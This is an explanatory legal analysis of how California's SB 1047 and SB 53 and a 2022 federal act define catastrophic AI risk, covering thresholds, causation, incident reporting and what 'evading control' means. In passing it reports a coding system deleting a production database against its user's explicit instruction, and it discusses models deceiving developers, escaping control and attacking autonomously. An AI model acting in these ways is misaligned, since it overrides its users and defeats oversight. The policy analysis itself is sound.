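# Outcome-based and pathway-based definitions of catastrophic risk from frontier AI in law

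## Outcomes, pathways and what a legal definition decides

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws regulating the most capable AI models because one of these models might someday contribute to a disaster. Each law needs a definition of the disasters it covers. The two basic options are to define them by the size of the harm or by the route that leads to it.

Suppose that a utility lets an AI system run a power grid. On a cold night the system misjudges demand, the grid fails and 80 people die. A test that asks only whether more than 50 people died counts the blackout as a catastrophe. A test limited to weapons, intentional crimes and escapes from human control may not count it: nobody built a weapon or meant any harm, and the operators could have switched the system off at any time. (A lawyer might still argue that a system nobody was watching had escaped control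 in some sense, so a good deal hangs on the exact wording.)

Ordinary talk about AI catastrophes mixes outcomes with the routes that lead to them. CalMatters, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), gave two examples of what the public fears: AI "creating a bioweapon or bringing down the power grid". The bioweapon is a route to mass death, while the failed grid is a result that many routes could produce. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) names the harms by route, as cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of human control. Companies that must obey a statute need a more exact definition.

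### Three kinds of definition

An outcome-based definition defines catastrophic risk by how much harm results or could result, whatever the cause. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes catastrophic and existential risks as risks of major consequences that are "widespread and difficult to reverse", without specifying how they arise.

A pathway-based definition defines a risk by how the harm comes about. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, proposed a nearly pure example in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The proposal would require developers in California to report an autonomous cyberattack by a model, or a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, "whether or not harm results".

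A combined definition requires both a harm of a stated size and a listed pathway. For example, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires that more than 50 people be killed or seriously injured, or that damage exceed $1 billion, through a weapon, an autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model evading control.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, an event as a change in circumstances, and a consequence as the outcome of the event. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. In these terms, an outcome-based definition concerns only the consequence, while a pathway-based definition concerns what comes before it.

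A threat model is a step-by-step account like this one, showing how a model's abilities could lead to a given harm. Chin prefers the phrase "risk pathway modeling", because "threat" suggests an attacker and some AI risks have none. The blackout, for example, involves no attacker. Developers also use threat models to get from outcomes to pathways. A company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) begins with a set of catastrophic outcomes to prevent, then maps the causal routes that could produce them.

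All of this applies only to models that the law covers. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls the most capable of these "frontier models". The state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They would not cover a specialised grid controller, no matter how many deaths it caused, so the blackout example requires a frontier model to be running the grid.

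### The parts of a definition

Drafters build these definitions from up to five parts, and a change in any of them can change the answer for the same event.

The severity threshold is the number of deaths or injuries, or the amount of damage, at which harm counts as catastrophic. Eighty deaths would exceed a threshold of 50 but fall far below the example in Chin's definition of catastrophic risk, "several million fatalities". Two people can therefore agree that a law should cover "catastrophic risk" while thinking of harms that differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands.

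A definition's list of pathways may be closed, so that only the listed pathways count, or open, so that they serve as examples. A purely outcome-based definition needs no list. What a closed list leaves out depends on the kinds of harm its drafters had in mind. Chin distinguishes harms of capability, in which a model succeeds at something people do not want, from harms of failure, in which it fails at something they do want. Chin also separates intended harms from accidents, and classes CBRN risk as an intended harm of capability. The blackout is an accident in which a model fails, so a closed list of weapons and crimes would exclude it.

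The definitions also differ in the causal link they require between model and harm. Under the EU AI Act, as LawAI notes, a "serious incident" is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm. California's legislature instead used the phrase "materially contribute". If a storm had brought down half the lines before the AI system made its mistake, the deaths would have two causes, and a court would have to decide whether the model's share was large enough.

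Whether separate deaths count toward the same total depends on how a definition groups them. A model that gives wrong drug doses might kill one patient in each of 60 hospitals. The total is above 50, but California's definition may never apply, because it requires the harm to arise from "a single incident" and each death looks like a separate one. The families' lawyers would presumably argue that one faulty update was the incident. A definition that adds up harm over a year, or over a model's lifetime, avoids this dispute.

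The last part is whether the definition covers risk or only harm that has happened. A developer who finds in testing that a model misjudges electricity demand has found a risk, but no harm has happened yet. A definition of risk can cover that developer, but it needs a standard of likelihood as well as a threshold of harm, because almost anything could kill 50 people. California's standard is "foreseeable and material". A definition of harm is easier to apply, but it applies only after the harm has happened, and it leaves out near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. One statute can use both approaches, as California's SB 53 does. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk, but by LawAI's count, three of its four categories of reportable incident require physical harm that has already occurred.

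### Overlap and union

A little set notation helps with the way the tests combine. Let H be the set of events whose harm reaches the severity threshold, and P the set of events that come about by a listed pathway. An outcome-based definition covers H and a pathway-based definition covers P. A combined definition covers only the overlap, H ∩ P. A definition that accepts either test covers the union, H ∪ P. Whatever the threshold and the list,

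H ∩ P ⊆ H ⊆ H ∪ P,

and the same holds with P in the middle. A combined definition is therefore never wider than either of its tests taken alone, and an either/or definition is never narrower.

With a threshold of more than 50 deaths and a closed list of weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control, three events come out as follows:

| Event | Outcome-based (H) | Pathway-based (P) | Combined (H ∩ P) | Either/or (H ∪ P) |
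|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid mistake, 80 deaths | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attack with a chemical weapon that a model helped to make, 80 deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evades its developer's control, nobody hurt | No | Yes | No | Yes |

For a definition of risk, the sets contain possible events instead of actual ones, and the relations between them stay the same.

Combined definitions are easy to misread, because the list inside them usually does work as an either/or. If the list has three pathways, any one of them is enough, but the harm test still applies on top: H ∩ (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ P₃). Published summaries of SB 53 have lost the brackets. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* sets out the harm test and the pathways as four alternatives joined by "or", which amounts to H ∪ P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ P₃, and CalMatters did much the same, treating a death toll, a chemical or biological weapon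 and a billion-dollar loss as separate ways to qualify. On the Forum's version, the risk that a model might slip out of a user's control for an afternoon and delete some files would be a catastrophic risk. Under the statute it would not be, without a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the required scale. (Both summaries also have "50 or more" people where the statute has "more than 50".)

An amendment that lowers the threshold from 50 deaths to ten would enlarge H, but it would not bring the blackout into a combined definition, because the blackout was already in H and is outside P. Adding "failure of a model that controls critical infrastructure" to the list of pathways would bring it in. The escaped model that hurt nobody is in P but outside H, so lengthening the list would not bring it in.

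### What a definition switches on

A legal definition matters because other sections of the law use the defined term when they impose duties, and in SB 53 much depends on one such phrase. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as the first state bill on potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law. The duties below come from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation.

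The term first determines what developers must assess and publish. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which the law defines as the developer's protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The framework sets out the developer's capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. These documents need not cover dangers outside the definition, though a developer may include them.

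Incident reporting also depends on the definition, but less completely. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Two of the four kinds of incident refer to catastrophic risk. One is harm from such a risk coming true, and the other is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. The other two kinds, which concern stolen or altered model weights and loss of control, have separate criteria.

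The same phrase determines which false statements the state can punish. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If grid failure through honest error is not a catastrophic risk, this ban doesn't cover a misleading statement about it, though consumer protection law may still apply. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they comply with their own frameworks, so a company that chose to cover grid failure in its framework could arguably face a penalty for lying about its compliance with that part. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue.

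Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents are protected from retaliation when they report concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers with power over the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's other rules or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". An engineer relying on the second ground must judge both whether the danger is serious and whether it fits the law's definition of catastrophic risk. California's older, more general whistleblower protections still apply.

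These duties may soon grow. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026), the Governor of California recommended changes including wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The reporting deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the legislature ties any new power to "catastrophic risk", the limits of that term will also limit the power. The legislature could instead write separate tests for separate duties. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to design thresholds around the goal of each policy, and a definition that suits a yearly planning document may work poorly for an urgent incident report.

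### A precedent from 2022

The US Congress had already combined a general outcome test with a list of named dangers in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, passed as part of that year's defense authorization law. The Act now appears in *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the US Code, which the federal government publishes online at govinfo.

Two of its terms are purely outcome-based. "Existential risk" means the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. "Global catastrophic risk" means the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Neither definition mentions a cause, so both apply equally to an engineered virus and an asteroid.

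Congress named specific hazards in its definition of a further term, "global catastrophic and existential threats". The text on govinfo first defines these by outcome, as threats that may have consequences severe enough to result in the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or in significant harm to human civilization. It then lists examples, including nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt climate change, and "intentional or accidental" threats from emerging technologies.

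These are only examples, so a hazard that Congress did not think of still counts if its consequences could be bad enough. In the notation above, the term covers H, and the list gives some of its members. AI does not appear by name, but it is plainly an emerging technology, and the word "accidental" can cover a system that makes a mistake. An AI error that threatened the systemic failure of the national grid would qualify regardless of the number of deaths, but a blackout in one city that killed 80 people probably would not.

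The list still affects which experts the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult. Every ten years, the Secretary must give Congress a report with expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and a comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones. The provisions on govinfo require the Secretary to consult experts regularly on each named hazard while preparing the report. The report can include an unlisted danger if someone raises it, but the law doesn't guarantee that experts will be consulted about it. The department has since published its first assessment, which Pielke reviewed in *Global Existential Risks*.

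Congress could probably use such broad language because the Act's duties fall on federal officials, who must study the risks, plan a response and run an exercise to test the plan. No company faces a fine for misjudging what would "set back human civilization". California's legislature, which was imposing duties on private developers and penalties for violating them, put numbers in its definition.

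## California's SB 1047 and its definition of critical harm

California's legislature first tried to define AI catastrophes for private developers in 2024, a year before SB 53, with SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February. The bill's definition contained only one number. Legislators had amended the bill ten times by late August, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The European Audiovisual Observatory reports final votes of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but New York's legislature used its central term, "critical harm", in the first version of the RAISE Act.

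The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". At first, these meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, plus expensive modifications of them. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of one remained. Unlike SB 53, the bill could have kept a model off the market, so its definition of critical harm mattered more.

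### The named categories

The definition begins with three combined tests, for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime.

The weapons category covers the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". It has no monetary damage threshold, so a radiological device that forced a city to abandon its port without hurting anyone would not qualify. The bill does not define "mass casualties", so a developer could not tell from the text how many victims were required or whether the injured counted as well as the dead.

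Under SB 1047, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure counts as a critical harm if it causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a model either carries it out or gives "precise instructions" for it. The definition would probably not cover an attack that hackers wrote themselves after taking general advice from a model. Nor would it probably cover the destruction of a film studio's archive, because the bill defines critical infrastructure as assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. The harm from a series of attacks is added together.

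The category for autonomous crime has the same two thresholds. The model must also act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must be a crime if a human did it, specifically one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

Criminal law developed those distinctions for people, and it is unclear how a court would apply them to a model. A June 2024 version of the bill would have had the court imagine a human "with the requisite mental state" doing the same thing as the model, but the final text dropped that phrase. If the court still imagines a human with a guilty mind, the grid blackout is a critical harm (assuming that 80 deaths are mass casualties), because a person who deliberately cut the power and killed 80 people would be a murderer. If the court must instead find something like recklessness in the model's own behaviour, an honest misjudgment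 probably isn't a critical harm.

### The residual clause

The definition ends with "grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity" to those in the named categories. This clause specifies no pathway and makes the list open-ended. Weapons, cyberattacks and crimes become examples that indicate how severe an unlisted harm must be.

In set notation, the named categories amount to H ∩ (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ P₃). The residual clause adds every other member of H that is a harm to public safety and security, which makes the full definition close to H. The blackout would qualify under this clause without any inquiry into mental state, again provided that 80 deaths are as severe as "mass casualties". A trading model that lost $500 million of a hedge fund's money probably would not qualify, because the loss would not endanger anyone's safety or security.

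The clause requires other harms to be of comparable severity but doesn't require them to be of a similar kind, so the broad reading seems better. A judge might still have read it more narrowly, because courts often take a general phrase at the end of a list to cover only things of the same kind as the listed items. Here that could mean attacks and crimes.

The bill required developers to assess before release whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and the breadth of the definition made this difficult. A developer can design a test for whether a model helps with nerve agents, but it is much harder to design one for grave harms that nobody has listed. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, asked legislators to remove what it called a "vague catch-all critical harm provision", but they kept it. Like the open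 list in the federal act of 2022, the clause allowed for dangers that the drafters had not foreseen.

The residual clause mattered more in an earlier version of the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the March text, shows that the cyberattack and crime categories originally covered only monetary damage. A cyberattack that killed hundreds of people but did less than $500 million of damage could have qualified as a critical harm only under the residual clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out the June version, which added mass casualties to both categories.

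| Part of the definition | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the model | Harm "significantly more difficult" to cause without it | Caused or enabled | Caused or materially enabled |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million | Same, if a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions |
| Autonomous crime | $500 million, any crime | Mass casualties or $500 million, serious or violent felony | Mass casualties or $500 million, crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
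| Residual clause | Comparably severe threats | Comparably severe harms | Same as June |
| Publicly available information | No separate exclusion | Excluded | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it |

### Causation and the exclusions

Every category, including the residual one, requires that a covered model "caused or materially enabled" the harm. "Caused" applies to a model that attacks a water system by itself. "Materially enabled" covers harm that people do with a model's help, such as when it supplies the missing step in making a chemical weapon. The word "materially" rules out trivial help, but the bill doesn't specify how much help is enough.

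The March version had a stricter test, which required that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that this definition might not cover a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, because the robot's creator could just as easily have stabbed people without it. Wiener and the sponsors explained that they had only meant to exclude cases where a model repeated information that people could find elsewhere, so the committee replaced the test with an exclusion for public information.

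In the final text, that exclusion covers information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. It covers a recipe that a model repeats from a library textbook, but probably not a model's explanation of why a would-be poisoner's batch failed. It does not protect the developer of the stabbing robot, because the robot does harm by acting rather than by providing information. The committee called its own version imperfect, partly because information online might have come from another advanced AI. The phrase about other sources partly addresses that concern, but it does not settle whether the exclusion applies when a website copies a covered model's answer.

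Another exclusion covers harms caused by a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do harm. It would apply if criminals attacked a hospital network with their own program and used a covered model only to write the ransom note. The last exclusion covers harms with no material connection to the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model. Because this list includes storage, a developer remains exposed when a thief copies a badly guarded model.

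SB 1047 set a much lower harm threshold for penalties than for critical harm. It would have let the Attorney General seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones, if the violation caused a death, an injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer neglected its precautions against critical harm and one person died as a result, the state could apparently have sought the penalty.

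### Safety incidents

The reporting duty depended on another term, the "artificial intelligence safety incident". It means an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" by any of these means:

- A covered model autonomously does something other than at a user's request.
- Someone steals, misappropriates, maliciously uses or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or the weights escape or get out by accident.
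- Technical or administrative controls critically fail, including controls on who can modify the model.
- Someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Developers therefore had to report some events before any harm occurred. The deadline was 72 hours after learning of the incident, or after learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one had happened. A model that evaded its developer's control and hurt nobody would not have caused a critical harm, but the developer would have had to report the escape if it demonstrably raised the risk of one. Only the item on unauthorised use could be read as requiring completed harm, and even there "to cause" may cover a failed attempt. (Wiener has since claimed that SB 1047 would have covered the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.)

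SB 1047 limits which incidents must be reported mainly by requiring that an incident raise the risk of critical harm. Models often do things nobody requested, but few of those actions make mass casualties more likely. Whether a theft of model weights counts depends on what the model can do, so a developer that had underestimated its model might also have failed to report the theft. The list of means by which an incident can raise the risk is closed, but the definition of "critical harm" includes a residual clause. A developer might therefore have had three days to decide whether an event had raised the risk of a harm that the bill does not name.

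An earlier, looser version covered a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected in April that "unsafe" was undefined, so developers would have to guess what to report. That wording had been removed by June. CalChamber also objected that developers of open-source models would have to monitor every later use. In the final version, the duty covers modified versions and copies only while the developer controls them, which addresses much of this second objection.

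The bill kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic had asked for 15 days, arguing that the shorter deadline would distract the people responding to an incident. In a second letter in August, Anthropic (2024) still listed short notice periods among its concerns.

### The dispute over the definitions

Critics called the bill's wording vague, but much of the wording they objected to was later removed. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, called the bill "troublingly vague" in August, citing its definition of artificial intelligence and its requirement of "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. The firm also objected that company officers would have to describe possible critical harms under penalty of perjury. It predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the lists less informative. The legislature then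 replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty of reasonable care and removed the perjury penalty. In a letter on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had added clarity, but still found substantial problems with the bill's basic design. The final bill still left "mass casualties" undefined and kept the residual clause, and on those two points the charge of vagueness seems fair.

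Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected in a letter of 7 August that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also pointed out that no standardised evaluations yet existed for confirming whether a system could cause a critical harm.

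Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that the bill focused on "very tangible risks", such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid, rather than existential risks. Other California bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. The definition of critical harm supports Wiener's description, since it covers $500 million of damage, which is far less severe than extinction. But in June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, had presented it as oversight in the face of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction".

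The two sides agreed more about the facts than these exchanges suggest. The same committee thought it possible but unlikely that the model behind ChatGPT could cause a critical harm, and Anthropic wrote that existing systems in most cases could not yet do so but probably would soon. They disagreed mainly about whether to legislate before the evidence was available. Wiener responded to the lack of settled tests by arguing that a state that waits for complete standards will never legislate.

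Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker, whereas SB 1047 was aimed at the developer whose model helped. Anthropic, which did not support the bill as it then stood, gave a good reason for treating developers differently from makers of ordinary tools. It argued that a developer can in principle train a model to refuse, while a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop.

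Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because he objected to which models it covered. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that left them out could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

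This objection is strong in the grid example, because the bill would have left out a cheap, specialised grid controller but applied to a covered model that only summarised emails. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the $100 million minimum for newly trained models, so the bill would still not have covered the controller. The objection is weaker for weapons, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window, and its developer may not know who is using it or why.

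In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Newsom did agree that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces "mass casualties" with a specific number, drops the residual clause and allows 15 days for incident reports, as Anthropic had requested.

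## California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The Act's definition, which AGORA reproduces, describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above one of two thresholds. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things. New York and Illinois have since adopted much the same wording.

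### Probability and expected harm

The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material" and sets no minimum probability. In law, "foreseeable" usually means what a reasonable person in the same position would anticipate, so a developer probably could not avoid the definition by declining to test for a danger. "Material" is less clear, and developers have to judge for themselves how likely a disaster must be for the risk to be material.

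If N is the number of people killed or seriously injured in an incident, the casualty test depends on P(N > 50), the probability of more than 50 victims. It does not depend on the expected number of victims, E[N]. The two measures can rank risks in opposite orders:

- A developer finds a 1% chance that its model will help someone carry out a nerve gas attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. This risk can qualify, if a 1% chance is material.
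- A developer finds a 90% chance that its model will help someone carry out a smaller attack that kills 40 people. The expected number is 0.9 × 40 = 36. This risk cannot qualify under the casualty test, because P(N > 50) is zero.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for AI risks should be based on expected harm, and by that measure the second risk is more than three times as bad as the first. California's rule has some justification, because a law about catastrophes needs a cutoff somewhere, and one attack with 1,000 victims can overwhelm a city's hospitals in a way that 25 separate attacks with 40 victims each might not. Still, it is strange for a safety law to leave out 40 probable deaths. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects similarly to the exclusion of a risk of 49 deaths, and notes that New York's existing whistleblower protections cover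 significant harm to even one person.

Real forecasts are less precise than these examples, which makes the gap smaller. A developer that expects about 40 deaths can rarely rule out 60. If it estimates a 20% chance of more than 50 deaths, the risk can qualify for the same reason that the 1% risk can.

### The model's share of the harm

The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a risk can qualify long before release. Under the Act, giving outside experts access mainly to evaluate a model does not count as deployment, but an accident during their tests could still arise from the model's development or use. As in SB 1047, the word "storage" extends the definition to theft of the model.

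The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, and the Act has no rule for subtracting the harm that would have happened anyway. For example, a group that could have killed 45 people with a crude chemical weapon might kill 60 because a model helped it make a purer agent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends separating the baseline harm from the additional harm that AI enables, here 15 deaths. SB 53 seems to count all 60. The purer agent reached every victim, and nobody could identify which 15 would have survived without it, which would weaken a developer's argument that its model contributed to only 15 of the deaths.

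### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would exceed the threshold, while exactly 50 deaths would not. The Act does not define "serious injury". *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) treats a data breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm as below both of California's thresholds. This assumes that psychological harm is not a serious injury. If a court decided that it could be, serious psychological injury to 1% of those users, or 100 people, would exceed the threshold for deaths and injuries.

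The casualty and property thresholds are alternatives, and harm of one kind does not count toward the other. An attack that kills 30 people and does $900 million of damage meets neither. If the Act instead expressed each harm as a share of its threshold and added the shares, this attack would score 30/50 + 900/1,000 = 1.5, well above the 1.0 that corresponds to either threshold alone.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", so stolen cryptocurrency and destroyed data can count along with burned buildings. A fall in the value of shares does not count. If a cyberattack destroys bank records worth $300 million and the bank's market value then falls by $5 billion, the loss under the Act is $300 million. It is less clear whether lost income counts. An attack that closes a port for a week might cost businesses $2 billion in sales without breaking or stealing anything, and a developer could reasonably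 argue that no property was damaged or lost.

### A single incident

If an AI system attacked ten banks and each attack cost $200 million, the total of $2 billion would exceed the Act's $1 billion threshold. But the losses count together only if the ten attacks are "a single incident", and the Act does not define that phrase.

The drafting history counts against adding together the harm from linked attacks. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July 2025 text, shows that the bill then covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Ten linked attacks are plainly a scheme. The legislature later deleted "scheme" and "course of conduct", and a court could infer that it meant to exclude what those terms covered.

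Insurance practice offers a broader way to group the attacks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes policies that limit the payout for a single underlying error. If a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit is $5 million, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total, because all the lawsuits come from one breach. By analogy, if the AI system used one flaw in shared banking software to attack all ten banks overnight, the attacks would count as one incident. Ten break-ins by different methods over a year would probably count as ten incidents. The analogy is limited because insurers write their own definitions and have a financial reason to group claims.

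Another argument for adding up the losses applies when the model has escaped. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the listed things, which include evading control. If a model escapes in March and attacks ten banks by June, the escape is arguably the incident, and the whole $2 billion arises from it. This argument doesn't apply if the model never escaped and a criminal left it running. It also wouldn't help with the case that worries LawAI, in which one model threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times.

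### Weapons, cyberattacks and crimes

The first pathway is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. A human can be in charge throughout. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, so the pathway applies whether the person receiving it is a novice or a trained chemist. The pathway does not cover conventional explosives, so a model that helped someone build a truck bomb that killed 200 people would not satisfy it.

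The second pathway covers cyberattacks and certain crimes, but only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". LawAI reads this as excluding any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs, no matter how large. This reading may exclude slightly too much. A hacker who gives the model one instruction and then leaves it to run has directed the attack but hardly supervised it, and a court could find that approving hundreds of steps without reading them is not "meaningful" oversight. But a $3 billion theft is outside this pathway if a criminal gang works alongside the model throughout.

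The legislature's reasons for choosing these pathways do not explain this difference between weapons and cyberattacks. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on a principle from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, that lawmakers should focus on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee reasoned that each pathway used to require expert knowledge. A search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. The same reasoning applies to a model that writes malware for an unskilled criminal, and the committee mentioned malware, but the definition excludes such an attack because the criminal supervises it.

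SB 53's cyberattack pathway is broader than SB 1047's in one respect, because the target need not be critical infrastructure. Destroying a film studio's archive could count if the loss exceeded $1 billion.

The listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense, which covers large frauds. The list omits manslaughter and negligent killing. If a careless human operator had caused the blackout that killed 80 people, a prosecutor might consider charging involuntary manslaughter, but murder requires malice. Like SB 1047, the Act leaves unclear how to treat a model's mental state, though an honest error probably would not qualify. The list also omits arson, although the July text covered any "serious or violent felony", which in California includes arson.

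### What it means to evade control

The third pathway is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The Act does not define this phrase or "loss of control", which appears in its list of reportable incidents.

Experts had no agreed definition of loss of control that the legislature could have adopted. In a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions from governments, researchers and other industries and found no consensus. They compared two definitions that large groups of experts had negotiated. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries, requires AI systems to operate outside anyone's control "with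 no clear path to regaining control".

The two definitions differ on a real incident in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. Stix and colleagues conclude that the European wording would arguably cover the incident, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but that the International AI Safety Report's wording would not, because regaining control was simple.

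If that database had belonged to a bank and its loss had cost $1.2 billion, whether SB 53's definition applied would depend on what "evading" means. The word doesn't imply a lasting escape, since a prisoner who slips past the guards for an hour has still evaded them. This makes California's phrase closer to the European one. But "evading" suggests getting around some restraint, and a court might find that a system that ignores an instruction has only malfunctioned. The bank's case would be stronger if the system had also switched off a safeguard that was blocking the deletion.

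The words "or user" widen the pathway. If a model escaped its user's control while its developer could still shut it down, the Act would apparently treat this as evasion. However, the model itself has to do the evading. If thieves copy a model's weights and run the copy on their own computers, where it follows their instructions, the developer has lost control of the copy, but the model has not evaded anyone.

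Stix and colleagues propose dividing loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. To find the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works, identified 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They placed the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

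California's $1 billion threshold is close to this line, which suggests that the harm test settles many of the cases that would otherwise require a precise definition of "evading control". If a model briefly ignores its user and deletes some holiday photos, nobody needs to decide whether it evaded control, because the harm is far too small. The wording matters when the harm is large and it is unclear whether the model evaded control, as with the bank's database.

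The three degrees are less help in those cases. Stix and colleagues meant to measure severity and persistence separately, persistence being how hard it is to stop the harm. In practice they used the same economic estimate for both, so their graph cannot distinguish a brief evasion that does enormous damage from a long one that does the same damage slowly. The cheapest of their 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so none of them falls into the lowest category or anywhere near the line. (They acknowledge that economic cost is an imperfect measure and that their boundaries are not exact.)

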